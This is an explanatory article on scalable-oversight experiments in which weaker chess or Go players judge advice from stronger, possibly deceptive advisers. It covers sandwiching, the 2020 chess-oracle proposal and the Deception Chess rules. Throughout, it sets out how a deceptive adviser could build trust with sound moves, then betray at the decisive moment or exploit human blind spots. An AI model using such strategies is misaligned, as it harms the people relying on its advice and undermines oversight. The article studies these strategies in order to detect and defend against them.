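# Humans judging advice from stronger chess and Go players as an experiment in oversight

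## Why chess and Go are used to study the oversight of stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. In some experiments, a weaker player, the judge, chooses moves in a board game with advice from a stronger player, the adviser, who may want the judge to win or may secretly want the judge to lose. Chess and Go suit this design because computer programs called engines now play both games far better than any person, so an experimenter can check afterwards whether the judge was right to follow a piece of advice.

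The problem behind these experiments is much older than AI. In a comment on Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), an essay on getting AI systems to use their full abilities for the people they serve, one reader gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. The reader says that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution in practice, and that an owner who also knew contract law would usually get a much better contract.

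*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) includes in the oversight problem systems that intentionally mislead the people who supervise them, a worse case than an honest mistake. A judge may be unable to tell the two apart, because in both cases the bad recommendation comes with reasons that the judge lacks the skill to check unaided.

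### The missing answer key

A method for supervising a stronger adviser is worth having only if the people who use it are right more often, and measuring that requires someone to mark their decisions. For most tasks of interest, nobody can. Tasks that human experts can mark test only the easier version of the problem, in which the adviser is not beyond those experts. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. If a company follows an AI system's advice on where to build a factory, the result takes years to show and depends partly on luck, and the company never learns what the rejected site would have earned.

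A chess engine removes this obstacle. The experimenter gives it the position the judge faced, and within seconds it evaluates the move the judge played and any move the judge turned down. The experimenter treats this evaluation as the ground truth, or correct answer, when scoring the judge's choice. Engines do make mistakes, but too rarely to matter much when scoring human players. The judge does not see the evaluation during play. An engine can also act as the adviser. The experimenter has it recommend a poor move and gets the real evaluation from a second copy.

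Scoring each decision separately also helps, because a game yields only one result, which depends on dozens of moves by both sides. A judge can follow bad advice and still win if the opponent blunders later.

### Sandwiching

The arrangement of judge, adviser and engine has a precedent in Cotra's essay. She started from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had been trained on a lot of medical text but had no particular tendency to give the best medical advice it could. She proposed that researchers practise on gaps of this kind by choosing a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. The approach is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In the discussion below the essay, Cotra agreed with a reader that the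 experts should be completely absent from the training process, since there will be no experts to ask in the situation that matters.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the idea into an experimental procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work from the model, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then examine the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and run the inner loop again. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, without correction from the experts, because only such a technique would carry over to systems no expert can check.

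In their own small trial, two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, which they could question in any way they liked. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level. The other answered questions about short stories of some 5,000 words and had five minutes to answer, too little time to read the story. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

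In that trial, Bowman and colleagues used no experts and scored the answers against the labels that came with the questions. In chess, an engine can replace those labels, and it can evaluate any position that comes up, including ones that nobody prepared. Chess also largely avoids a problem the trial had with differences in skill. In each group, one participant scored far higher without help than the others: 84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both beat the assistant, so the researchers had to exclude them from the results. Chess players normally have ratings, so an experimenter can choose a judge and an adviser with a known gap in strength before the game starts.

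The more important difference is in the top layer of the sandwich. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which studies people who describe the software they want and have a language model write it, still measures results against expert supervision. With human experts as the top layer, the method works only for systems that some human can still outperform. Cotra saw this limit and asked how anyone would verify that a model was doing its best once it had surpassed all humans at a task with no clear measure of success. In chess the top layer is a machine, so even the world's best player could be the judge.

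Cotra did not, however, recommend board games for the work she had in mind. Go has a precise signal, the win or loss, which with enough training can bring out a program's full playing strength by itself. She wanted researchers to work on tasks without such a signal, like health advice. This is a fair objection to using Go to practise *training* a system. It applies less to the experiments with judges and advisers, which take the adviser's skill as given and test what a person can do with the advice when they have to commit to a move long before the game is won or lost.

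### Ratings and the size of the gap

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should collect roughly 91 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5.

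ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that Magnus Carlsen topped the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, his lowest since November 2010. The strongest engine on ordinary processors, the free program Stockfish, had a rating of about 3650 in November 2026 on the list of CCRL, a group that rates engines by playing them against one another. By the rating formula, the 846-point difference means that Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

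That figure deserves some caution because engines earn their ratings against engines and people earn theirs against people, while the formula strictly holds only among players in the same pool. The lists for chess variants with shuffled starting positions that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, published for the same group show how much the pool matters. Stockfish 18 is rated 3829 on one of them and 4093 on another. Banks also urges readers to consult other lists.

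Match results leave no doubt that chess programs are stronger than the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats that match as the point at which chess programs became superhuman. In August 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish, two with help from an older engine and two with an extra pawn, and lost each pair by 1½ to ½. By 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that it could match the human champion using a thousandth of his thinking time. Programs have kept improving since. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points on the previous version, and a 44-point lead means scoring about 56 points in 100 games against it.

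Cotra writes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays better moves than the best human players, and probably also makes moves that those players could not reliably recognise as good.

### Reading moves and evaluations

A little notation is enough to follow the games. Columns are lettered a to h, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. A move is written as a capital letter for the piece (K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight) and the square where it lands. A move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, + a check, # checkmate, O-O castling on the king's side, and ?? a blunder. Three dots after the move number indicate a move by Black.

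In 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6, each side moves the pawn in front of its king forward two squares, White brings out the queen to attack Black's pawn on e5, and Black defends the pawn with a knight.

Players count material in pawns. A knight or a bishop is worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. An engine reports its evaluation in the same unit, usually as centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and by common convention a positive number favours White. The evaluation also takes into account king safety, piece activity and anything the engine finds by calculating ahead. In the position above, 3.Bc4 is a sensible move for White. It brings out a bishop, creates a threat and leaves the evaluation near zero. The capture 3.Qxe5+?? is a blunder, because Black's knight takes the queen. White has given up nine pawns' worth of material for one, and the evaluation falls to around −800 centipawns. The usual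 measure of how bad a decision was is the difference between the evaluations of the best move and the move played, here about 800 centipawns. This measure has to be read in context, because a loss of 100 centipawns can decide a level game but means little to a player who is already a queen ahead.

Counting material can also mislead a judge. Strong players sometimes sacrifice a piece for an attack that makes up for the loss later, and the sacrifice looks like a mistake to a judge who doesn't foresee this.

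In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has no pieces of different value to count, so its engines usually express an evaluation as a probability of winning or a lead in points.

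### Finding a move, judging a move, judging an adviser

Advice from a stronger player changes the skills the weaker player needs. For example, Black could be the judge in the game above after 3.Bc4, when White threatens checkmate by capturing on f7 with the queen.

Without an adviser, Black has to notice the threat and *find* a good answer, such as 3...g6, which attacks the queen and blocks its path.

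With an adviser, Black has to judge a move that somebody else proposes. Suppose the adviser recommends 3...Nf6 because it develops a knight and attacks the queen. Both statements are true, but the move loses at once to 4.Qxf7#. Black can reject it without finding a better move, just by trying out White's replies, because the refutation is only one move deep. This example is hopeful for oversight, since checking a move is easier than finding one. But the advantage shrinks as refutations get deeper. Playing out a line, that is, continuing the game from the recommended move to see who wins, tests the move only as well as someone plays the other side. A judge who chooses weak replies for the opponent will accept a losing move as sound. If Cotra is right about AlphaGo Zero, even the best Go players sometimes cannot find the replies needed to test a move, so showing them the move is not enough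 for them to judge it.

The adviser's honesty is a separate question. Whoever recommended 3...Nf6 may want Black to lose, or may have overlooked the mate, as beginners often do. One bad move is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and it becomes stronger evidence only if the judge knows that the adviser is too good to have missed the reply. Good moves are weak evidence of honesty, because a deceptive adviser can recommend twenty sound moves and save the bad one for the moment when it decides the game. A judge can also play well without knowing whom to trust, for instance when an honest and a deceptive adviser recommend the same move.

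An engine can score the moves a judge finds and the proposals a judge accepts or rejects, but it can't be used to check a judge's view of anyone's intentions. For that, the experimenter uses the record of who received which instructions before the game. A judge may do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, and the chess and Go experiments don't all measure the same thing. In the Deception Chess games of 2023, a single player had to assess both moves and advisers, while the evidence from professional Go mostly concerns the moves people find themselves.

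## The 2020 proposal for chess oracles that may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study AI oracles, in an experiment where the judge doesn't know whether the adviser is honest. An oracle here is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages. People could ask a very capable oracle how to cure cancer, for example, without giving it any other means of acting. This protection is incomplete, because a hostile oracle can still do harm if people act on its answers. Miller and colleagues consider the approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short time at best.

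### Four players and a known probability

The design has four players, all of them machines at first. The judge, called the "advisee" in the paper, plays a game against an opponent. Before the game, a random draw gives the judge either an honest adviser (the "friendly oracle") or a deceptive one (the "anti-aligned oracle"). The judge knows the probability of each but not which one it has. Before every move, the adviser sends a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Both advisers have more computing power than the judge and play much better.

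The proposed training follows the example of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Miller and colleagues hoped that self-play would also produce a judge and two advisers with far better strategies than people could design.

Under the proposal, the judge and the opponent would be equally strong without advice, so that any advantage from the adviser would show in the results. Using copies of the same program for both would not guarantee this, because training with advisers may change how well the judge plays alone. The experimenters would have to test the two against each other without advisers and adjust their computing power until they were even. The opponent should also train separately, without taking the advisers into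 account, because people's first questions to a real oracle would probably be about the natural world, which does not adapt to the answers.

They most wanted to find the probability of honesty below which the trained judge ignores all advice. They compare a judge that stops listening below 40% with one that stops only below 20%. The second would be better news for oversight, because it would mean a judge can benefit from an adviser that is probably hostile.

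To find this threshold, the experimenters have to know whether the judge is using the advice, since a judge who plays the recommended move may have intended to play it anyway. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge commit to a move before seeing the advice. Afterwards the judge may only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed, so every switch is an effect of the advice. The drawback is that a judge who learns something from a suggestion can't use it to choose any other move.

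### When blind following pays

A judge who cannot evaluate advice should sometimes follow it even if the adviser is probably hostile. In Miller and colleagues' example, a prize is behind one of N doors, the adviser knows which one, and the judge may open only one. A judge who picks at random wins with probability 1/N. A judge who follows the advice wins with probability p, the chance that the adviser is honest, so following it is better when p is greater than 1/N. With 100 doors, following an adviser who has a 2% chance of being honest doubles the judge's chance of winning.

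The threshold is this low because the judge has so little to lose. In chess, a competent player's own move is often close to the best one, so honest advice adds only a little, while one piece of deceptive advice can cost a knight. Let g be the average gain from following honest advice and l the average loss from following deceptive advice, both compared with the judge's own move. Blind following pays only if

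pg > (1 − p)l, which is the same as p > l/(g + l).

For the doors, g is 1 − 1/N and l is 1/N, and the formula gives 1/N again.

With the invented values p = 1/3, g = 50 centipawns and l = 300 centipawns, pg is about 17 and (1 − p)l is 200, so a judge who follows blindly loses about 183 centipawns per recommendation on average. To break even, the judge would need an adviser who is honest with probability 300/350, or about 86%.

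A judge who can tell good moves from bad ones, even imperfectly, can benefit from a less reliable adviser. With the same numbers, if the judge accepts 90% of honest recommendations, the average gain from honest advice is 1/3 × 0.9 × 50 = 15 centipawns per recommendation. The advice then helps only if the judge accepts fewer than 7.5% of deceptive recommendations, because at 7.5% the average loss is 2/3 × 0.075 × 300, also 15 centipawns.

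Miller and colleagues set the probability of deception high enough that ignoring every recommendation is better than following every one. Any benefit would therefore have to come from the judge's ability to choose which recommendations to follow. In the illustration, following every recommendation stops helping when the probability that the oracle is honest falls to 86%. A trained judge who kept listening until that probability fell to 40% would show how much the ability to choose helps.

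The formula is a simplification because it treats every recommendation from a deceptive adviser as bad, although a deceiver can give sound advice for most of the game. It also gives a centipawn the same value in every position. In a nearly hopeless position the judge has almost nothing left to lose, so l is close to zero and even advice from a probable enemy is worth trying. Accepting advice in such a position reveals little about how well a judge handles doubtful advice. Miller and colleagues suggest tracking the judge's own estimate of its winning chances, to see whether it takes advice only when desperate. They also suggest a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score and so almost always has something left to lose.

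### Whether an honest adviser can prove itself

The judge's problem would be much easier if an honest adviser could prove its honesty. Claiming to be honest does not help, because a deceiver would make the same claim. The honest adviser has to do something that a deceiver would not or could not do. Miller and colleagues use another game with doors to work out when this is possible.

The judge opens two of many doors, one after the other, and keeps whatever is behind them. One door hides a large prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The adviser knows what is behind each door and suggests a door before each choice.

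Suppose there are ten doors and the prizes are worth 100 and 10 (the numbers here and below are again only illustrative). An honest adviser points to the great prize first and the small prize second, so the judge ends with 110. A deceptive adviser can leave the judge with less by pointing to an empty door first. The judge then stops trusting it and picks one of the other nine doors at random, which is worth about 12 on average. If the deceiver instead copied the honest adviser's first suggestion to win the judge's trust, the judge would already have 100, and the deceiver could withhold only the remaining 10. A judge who finds the great prize behind the first door can therefore trust the second suggestion.

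Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is separating if honest and deceptive advisers behave differently, so that the judge learns which one it has. In a *pooling equilibrium*, both behave alike and the judge learns nothing. The separation here also requires that the adviser is likely enough to be honest, since otherwise the judge would not open the first suggested door.

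A small change to the rules removes the separation. Suppose one of the empty doors now hides a trap that goes off only if the judge opens that door second, and that does 1,000 in harm, much more than the great prize is worth. The deceiver now benefits from giving away the great prize, because the trust it earns lets it send the judge into the trap and leave the judge with −900. The deceiver would also do anything an honest adviser could do to earn trust for the second suggestion.

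The judge now learns nothing about the adviser from finding the great prize, so the probability of honesty is still p, but the judge must still open a second door. One of the nine remaining doors is worth 10, one is worth −1,000 and the others are empty, so a random choice loses 110 on average. Following the adviser is worth 10p − 1,000(1 − p), which is better than a random choice only if p is above about 88%. The judge is again following blindly, and the threshold is much higher than in the first door game.

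The argument assumes, though Miller and colleagues do not say so, that a judge who opens the trapped door first cannot tell it from an empty one. If the judge could recognise the trap, an honest adviser could point to that door first, while it is harmless, and to the great prize second. A deceiver would not want to copy this, because with the trap gone it could at worst leave the judge with nothing. It would do more harm by pointing to an empty door first, since the judge would then make a random second choice that loses about 99 on average. The judge could therefore trust an adviser that pointed to the trap first, having seen it give up its power to do harm.

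Chess has features of both games. One blunder can undo twenty good moves, as the trap does. But good moves also build a lead, and a judge who is far enough ahead may win without more help. When the judge is ahead, an honest adviser might recommend exchanging queens, which often leaves fewer ways for later bad advice to lose the game. A deceiver who recommended the same exchange would hurt its own chances of making the judge lose.

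Miller and colleagues also describe a "false separating equilibrium", in which the judge wrongly believes it has identified an honest adviser. This is a mistake by the judge and not strictly an equilibrium, because a judge who knew the deceiver's strategy would not draw that conclusion. The possibility of such mistakes matters more when the judges are people.

### Advice that looks good to a person

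Miller and colleagues planned to bring in human judges after the machines had trained. With human players, even an honest adviser whom the judge trusts needs to know more than the best move. An adviser that knew whether every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play would still find no move in a drawn position that improves on the draw. But some draws are so easy that a grandmaster never loses them, while others require the opponent to find a series of difficult moves. To help its judge win, the adviser should steer towards the difficult draws, so it must know what people find difficult. It cannot learn this by playing only against itself.

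A deceptive adviser needs to know even more about people, because an obvious blunder would give it away. Miller and colleagues expect it to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out to be bad a few moves later. Which moves look good depends on the player. In the example from the previous section, the recommendation 3...Nf6 might fool a beginner, but a club player would see the checkmate and stop listening to the adviser.

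The deceiver also needs the opponent to punish the bad move it recommends. If the opponent misses the refutation, the judge may notice it afterwards, and the deceiver loses its influence before the game is decided. Since the design makes the judge and the opponent equally strong, the deceiver has to find a mistake that the judge overlooks but the opponent punishes. This is somewhat easier because the opponent sees the position after the bad move, when the refutation is one move closer. Waiting for a better opportunity is also risky, since each sound recommendation made to gain trust may bring the judge closer to a position they can win without help.

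Chris Land, a chess master who volunteered for later games with human advisers, describes a simpler form of deception. When he shows students a position and asks which of three moves is best, they compare the three and overlook a fourth that gives checkmate at once. A deceiver could exploit this by recommending a weak move and comparing it only with weaker ones. Having the judge commit to a move before hearing any advice should give some protection, because the judge then has to look at the whole board first.

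An honest adviser's best moves may look wrong to the judge. Miller and colleagues cite John Nunn's study of endgame databases, which contain perfect play for positions with few pieces, as evidence that optimal moves can look strange. A suspicious judge may reject such a move, and even a trusting one may not know how to follow it up, so the adviser may do better to recommend a plainer move. For example, if the best move gains 50 centipawns but the judge accepts it only 30% of the time, recommending it gains 15 centipawns on average. Recommending a move that gains 30 centipawns and that the judge accepts 90% of the time gains 27 on average.

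If the judge followed only advice they could understand, the adviser's extra strength would be partly useless, because the judge's understanding would limit which moves the adviser could recommend. Miller and colleagues thought that training might lead to this strategy. If it turned out to be the best one, they would take that as a reason to think that comprehensibility is the key to dealing with more powerful oracles.

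### Other versions of the experiment

The judge could also get advice from both kinds of adviser in the same game without knowing which adviser made which suggestion. The deceptive adviser could make more of the suggestions, so that any one of them would be more likely to be bad. Miller and colleagues were especially interested in letting the two advisers argue over their recommendations in front of the judge. They note that this resembles debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one.

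They also suggest replacing chess with a mathematical function. The judge chooses the inputs and receives the output as a payoff. If the judge can easily calculate the output, a deceiver can only waste a little time. If the judge can calculate it only for some inputs, an honest adviser will probably look for the best of those. The hardest case is when the judge can only estimate the output, with some error. An honest adviser will then look for inputs with high outputs, while a deceiver will look for inputs whose outputs the judge overestimates. An attractive suggestion is therefore likely to be either much better or much worse than it appears, and the judge can't treat its own errors as random. A chess player is in the same position when the adviser knows which bad moves the player tends to like.

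### Limits and dangers

The experiment would provide stronger evidence if it failed than if it succeeded. In a shorter workshop version with the same title, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) add that if players could not use the oracles to improve their chess, the oracle approach as a whole would be less likely to work. Miller and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that practice with chess oracles would not prepare people for a system that could manipulate its controllers into acting against their own interests. They also worry that developers who had outsmarted a chess oracle might think they could safely handle a general one.

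Their answer is to vary the games, skill gaps, message lengths and probabilities of honesty. If the same strategies worked in every version, that would be some reason to expect them to work with a general oracle. If they worked only under certain conditions, people could plan to consult such an oracle only under those conditions. But even consistent results across games would not address the problem of manipulation, because these tasks give the adviser little to manipulate beyond the judge's choices in the task.

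The dangers that Miller and colleagues describe come mostly from tasks outside chess. A deceptive adviser helping a judge design a bridge in a simulation would try to introduce a serious flaw that is hard to detect. Someone could use the plans to deceive real builders, or an engineer could come across a mislabelled copy and build from it. In a biology simulation, the deceiver might search for dangerous viruses that look beneficial. Miller and colleagues suggest that experimenters could sometimes erase the deceiver's strategies before anyone sees them. The method of making deceptive advisers is also dangerous if it reaches people who want to use it. However, the researchers argue that if such systems are coming anyway, the research would help people learn to detect them.

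### What researchers have built since

Six years later, no published experiment seems to have trained the four players, so nobody has measured the threshold at which a trained judge stops listening to advice. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a survey of chess research, lists reliance on advice among the topics studied in human players and describes comparable questions as less developed for artificial players. The closest all-machine system is probably the testbed in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). In it, language models choose chess moves as a group and one of them may be deceptive, but there is no weaker judge.

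Training the proposal's deceptive oracle looks easier now. Training it against a machine judge would teach it to fool machines rather than people, and people can't play the millions of games it would need. A program that imitates human players could stand in for them. In 2020 Miller and colleagues already pointed to a version of AlphaZero that predicted human moves and had some success in predicting serious mistakes. Similar programs, called Maia networks, may since have helped to train the Leela odds bots, which start a game with fewer pieces than their human opponents. A reader suggests this, with considerable uncertainty, in a comment on *some data from leelapieceodds*. If this is right, developers have already used imitation players to train a program to exploit human weaknesses, although that program plays against people rather than advising them.

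Human judges faced deceptive advisers in the first game of *Deception Chess*, in 2023, which required none of this training because other people played the advisers.

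## The rules of Deception Chess and the disputes over them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, came up with the idea for Deception Chess. In 2023 he suggested on Facebook that someone test whether people play better chess when three experts advise them and two are lying. A LessWrong user called Zane turned this into a protocol in *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023), a short post that also asked for volunteers. GreaterWrong's index of chess posts, *Chess*, lists it under 25 October 2023 with 54 comments. Some of the volunteers also argued about the rules.

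Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Zane presents the chess test as a way to see whether people can "have AI do their alignment homework" when they can't trust the AI to be accurate.

### The three roles

Player A is the judge, who plays the game and hears the advice while "trying to determine who is trustworthy". Player B is the opponent, "normally better at chess than A but worse than the advisors". The three C players are the advisers, one of whom honestly tries to help A while the other two try to make A lose. Zane picks the three advisers before a random draw decides which of them lie, so A can't work out who is lying from the selection. Zane preferred A to be new to chess, and adopted a suggestion from a user called GoteNoSente to make B a computer at a fixed level.

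The order of strength is meant to make the result informative. A would normally lose to B, so a win suggests that the advice helped, and the advisers can offer useful help because they would normally beat B. One commenter imagined a novice as A, a B rated about 1700 and advisers rated about 2200. By the rating formula, an adviser rated 500 points above B should score about 95 points in 100 games against B. The commenter thought extra thinking time might be worth 100 rating points but far less than 500, so the exact time limits would not change the order of strength.

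Zane said poker and backgammon were not used because the experiment needed three distinct levels of skill. Luck lets the weaker player win too often in those games. On a measure of how reliably skill decides a game, one reader put Go at 83.3%, chess at 72.9% and backgammon at 53.6%. Another reader had suspected that liars would find it easier to fool the judge in games of chance, and that such games were a better model of the real problem.

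Commenters also wanted control games. A few fast games between A and B, and between B and the advisers, would confirm the order of strength, and repeating them at the end would show whether A had improved. Another control would give A three honest advisers. Even honest advisers can cause A to lose, for example when A takes an opening move from one and the follow-up from another who had a different plan. Without this control, the organisers might blame such a loss on the liars.

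A win by A is weaker evidence of good judgement than the order of strength suggests. Suppose A can't tell the advisers apart, picks one at random and plays every move that adviser recommends. The adviser is honest one time in three, and A then scores about 0.95 against a B who is 500 points weaker than the adviser. Even if the liars always bring about a loss, A's expected score is about 0.32 per game. This is the blind following described in the previous section, and it helps a novice a great deal here because they would almost never beat B alone. Judges would have to win clearly more than a third of their games to show that they can recognise good advice.

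A has one advantage over the judge in the 2020 oracle proposal, who hears a single adviser. Because one of A's three advisers is honest, all three will recommend the same bad move only if the honest one misjudges it. Beyond that, counting votes doesn't help. In *Deception Chess*, a Chess.com notice seeking more players, a user pointed out that A might distrust any move that two advisers recommend, since the liars are in the majority. But if A always sided with the third adviser, one liar could back the honest adviser's move and leave the other liar to recommend the bad one. The person who posted the notice added that liars could earn trust by recommending good moves before a bad one.

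### Playing out the advice

One commenter argued that A doesn't need to understand the advice or identify the liars. On each turn, the advisers could play full games against one another from the current position, and A could copy the move of whoever won most often. A liar who played badly would lose and have no influence, and one who wanted to be copied would have to play good moves to win. A would get good moves either way, so the only remaining question would be how to do this in less time.

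With two liars, this procedure can fail because one can lose to the other on purpose to make a bad move look strong. A stricter version prevents this by having each adviser defend their own recommendation against both of the others. A then plays the move whose proposer had the best result in the worse of their two matches. Any liar has to face the honest adviser, who will try to refute the bad move. If the three are equally strong and play enough games, only a sound move passes. Even with one game per match, this takes six games per turn. At ten minutes a game, that is an hour per move and 40 hours for a 40-move game.

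Zane ruled out rehearsals, however much time there was, because nobody can try an alignment plan in a faraway galaxy, check whether the galaxy is destroyed and then decide what to do on Earth. Chess does allow rehearsals, so Zane wanted the rules to forbid them and keep the game close to the alignment problem it represents.

The commenter answered that such a ban has no clear boundary, since anyone who can type in a chat can play chess there. For example, one adviser might recommend moving a rook to d4. A second objects that a knight can take it, the first replies that the queen then wins by going to d6, and the second says that a bishop move to f7 breaks up the attack. The advisers are explaining their advice, as the rules allow, but in doing so they have played two moves for each side.

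To fix this, the commenter proposed that the advisers not talk freely with one another, and that each send only one recommendation and perhaps one reply to a question from A. Zane agreed that this was a problem and considered either adopting this limit or setting a time limit too short for long exchanges. Zane expected real advisers to argue with each other too, but thought the world was so complicated that arguing about a plan would still be very different from carrying it out.

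The limit puts the honest adviser at a disadvantage. A liar can support a bad move with a line of play in which the opponent answers weakly, and the honest adviser can't point out the better answer unless A asks. In debate, the weaker judge is supposed to use such replies to find out who is right. A game without them tests whether A can assess reasons alone, so a failure would be weak evidence against debate.

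Another suggestion was to limit how far ahead an adviser may give concrete moves, for instance to six half-moves (three by each side). Beyond that, the adviser could speak only in general terms, such as "more active pieces". This seems the better compromise, because the honest adviser could still show a short refutation like the checkmate after 3...Nf6, but no adviser could spell out a game to the end. A limit on the number of characters might backfire, because advisers could use a short message most efficiently by listing moves without explaining them.

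The same dispute arose over the time limit. Zane favoured a long one, perhaps four hours a side, but not long enough for a whole extra game. An alternative was to give the advisers four minutes to write on each move and A another four to decide. One volunteer thought 24 hours per move would be closer to scientific research. Another commenter wanted A to have ample time, because a failure caused by lack of time shows little about whether the advice could be judged. But giving A more time to think also gives the advisers more time to play out the position.

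### Engines and prediction markets

Zane did not want the advisers to use engines. The advisers were supposed to explain their own reasoning, or lie about it, and one who passes on a Stockfish move may not know why it is good. A volunteer worried that even without engines, advisers would justify their moves with tactics a casual player could not follow. Zane replied that this was the point of the experiment. If A can't follow the reasoning well enough to judge the advice, people who ask AI systems how to solve alignment may not be able to judge the answers either.

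An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false, like the reasons given earlier for 3...Nf6. Land observed that weak players' written comments tend to be true but not the most relevant. He added that this also happens at higher levels, and that he misses things stronger players see.

After the first game, readers discussed relaxing the ban on engines. If only the liars had one, they would be much stronger than the honest adviser and would probably win easily. One reader thought that giving everyone an engine would favour honesty, because ordinary engines are built to find the best move, which is what the honest adviser needs. The reader also argued that in board games where some players secretly work against the rest, details usually help the side telling the truth, since invented ones take more effort and can lead to contradictions, and an engine supplies plenty of detail.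 However, a liar could also enter several bad moves into an ordinary engine and choose the one with the longest refutation. As a compromise, another reader suggested letting each adviser consult an engine about three times per game. A liar could then save a consultation for the betrayal, and the honest adviser would not know when it was coming.

The commenter who proposed playing out also suggested a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. The advisers would bet on who wins from a given position, then play it out to settle the bets. Suppose a liar praises a move after which A's side wins only 20% of the time. To back up the praise, the liar buys shares at 50 cents that pay a dollar if A's side wins, and loses an average of 30 cents per share. A could see which advisers were running out of money. Zane rejected the market, like the full games, because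 the bets would have to be settled before A moves.

Zane would have allowed a different market, in which other inexperienced players bet on which adviser was honest. A real decision-maker could consult such a market, and the organisers could settle the bets after the game from the record of roles. But somebody would probably check the advice with an engine and bet on the result, making the market unrealistically accurate. The commenter proposed admitting only the advisers. That would keep outsiders away, but two of the three traders would then be liars, and they would lose nothing on their bets during the game unless someone played the positions out.

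### How strong A and B should be

A reader of the first game's report pointed out that Yudkowsky had not required B to be stronger than A. Beating a weaker B would prove little, but a loss would be more damning, since A could have won without advice. The reader suggested running the test both ways, perhaps without telling A which kind of opponent it was. If B were rated 200 points below A, A should score about 76 points in 100 games without advice, and a much lower score with advisers would show that listening to them did harm. A single loss would not show this, because A would sometimes lose anyway.

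If B is as strong as A, as in the 2020 proposal, A would need some ability to choose between recommendations to score clearly above half. A can expect half the points by ignoring all advice, and no more than about a third by following one random adviser throughout. Another reader favoured such an opponent and suggested ten games in a row, with five wins as the baseline. Even over ten games, if none is drawn, a player who ignores all advice would win eight or more about once in 18 attempts.

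Volunteers also disagreed with Zane's preference for beginners. One thought that total beginners would be easy to deceive and wanted a decent club player as A, with advisers 300 to 500 points stronger. The same volunteer predicted that, for the same gap in strength, better players would be much harder to fool, and that a grandmaster would consistently spot the liar. Another volunteer, who had last played as a teenager four decades earlier, offered to be A because they knew almost nothing about chess but hoped they were pretty good at judging arguments. Success by this volunteer would have been more encouraging for oversight than success by a grandmaster, since it would suggest that skill with arguments can partly replace knowledge of the subject.

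### A single move or a single adviser

A reader also proposed replacing the full game with a single decision, in a position where weak players are unsure and strong players agree. This would take less time and give less noisy results for the time spent. It would also stop A from learning whom to trust by seeing how earlier advice turned out. The reader considered such hindsight unrepresentative, though very valuable in practice, and wanted to know whether debate could add anything to it. Richard Willis soon tried single positions in *AI debate* (2023), where readers judged a written argument.

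However, a single move is weak evidence of how strong the person recommending it is. Chess ratings run from roughly 800 to 3500, and a gap of about 300 points is enough to tell two players apart, which gives about ten distinguishable levels. One estimate treats a game as 30 separate moves and divides by the square root of 30, which leaves fewer than two levels for a single move. Using critical positions helps because strong and weak players differ more in them, but a test of this kind would still need many positions.

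A reader who wanted the game to be more realistic proposed a single adviser with a secret, randomly drawn goal. The adviser might want to keep both bishops for as long as possible and otherwise give excellent advice. A would have to decide how much of the advice to follow, with no other adviser to object when the adviser's goal conflicted with A's. A related variant keeps three advisers but removes the guarantee that one of them is honest. A could then no longer be reassured by their agreement, because, as a reader warned, three liars with engines could agree on a strong-looking move that loses.

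All these versions need people, but few signed up, and even fewer were strong enough to advise. One reader suggested filling all five places with language models that had access to chess programs of different strengths. The Chess.com notice ends with an announcement that the organiser had cancelled the experiment, and Zane later wrote about never getting past organising two games.

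## Two games of Deception Chess

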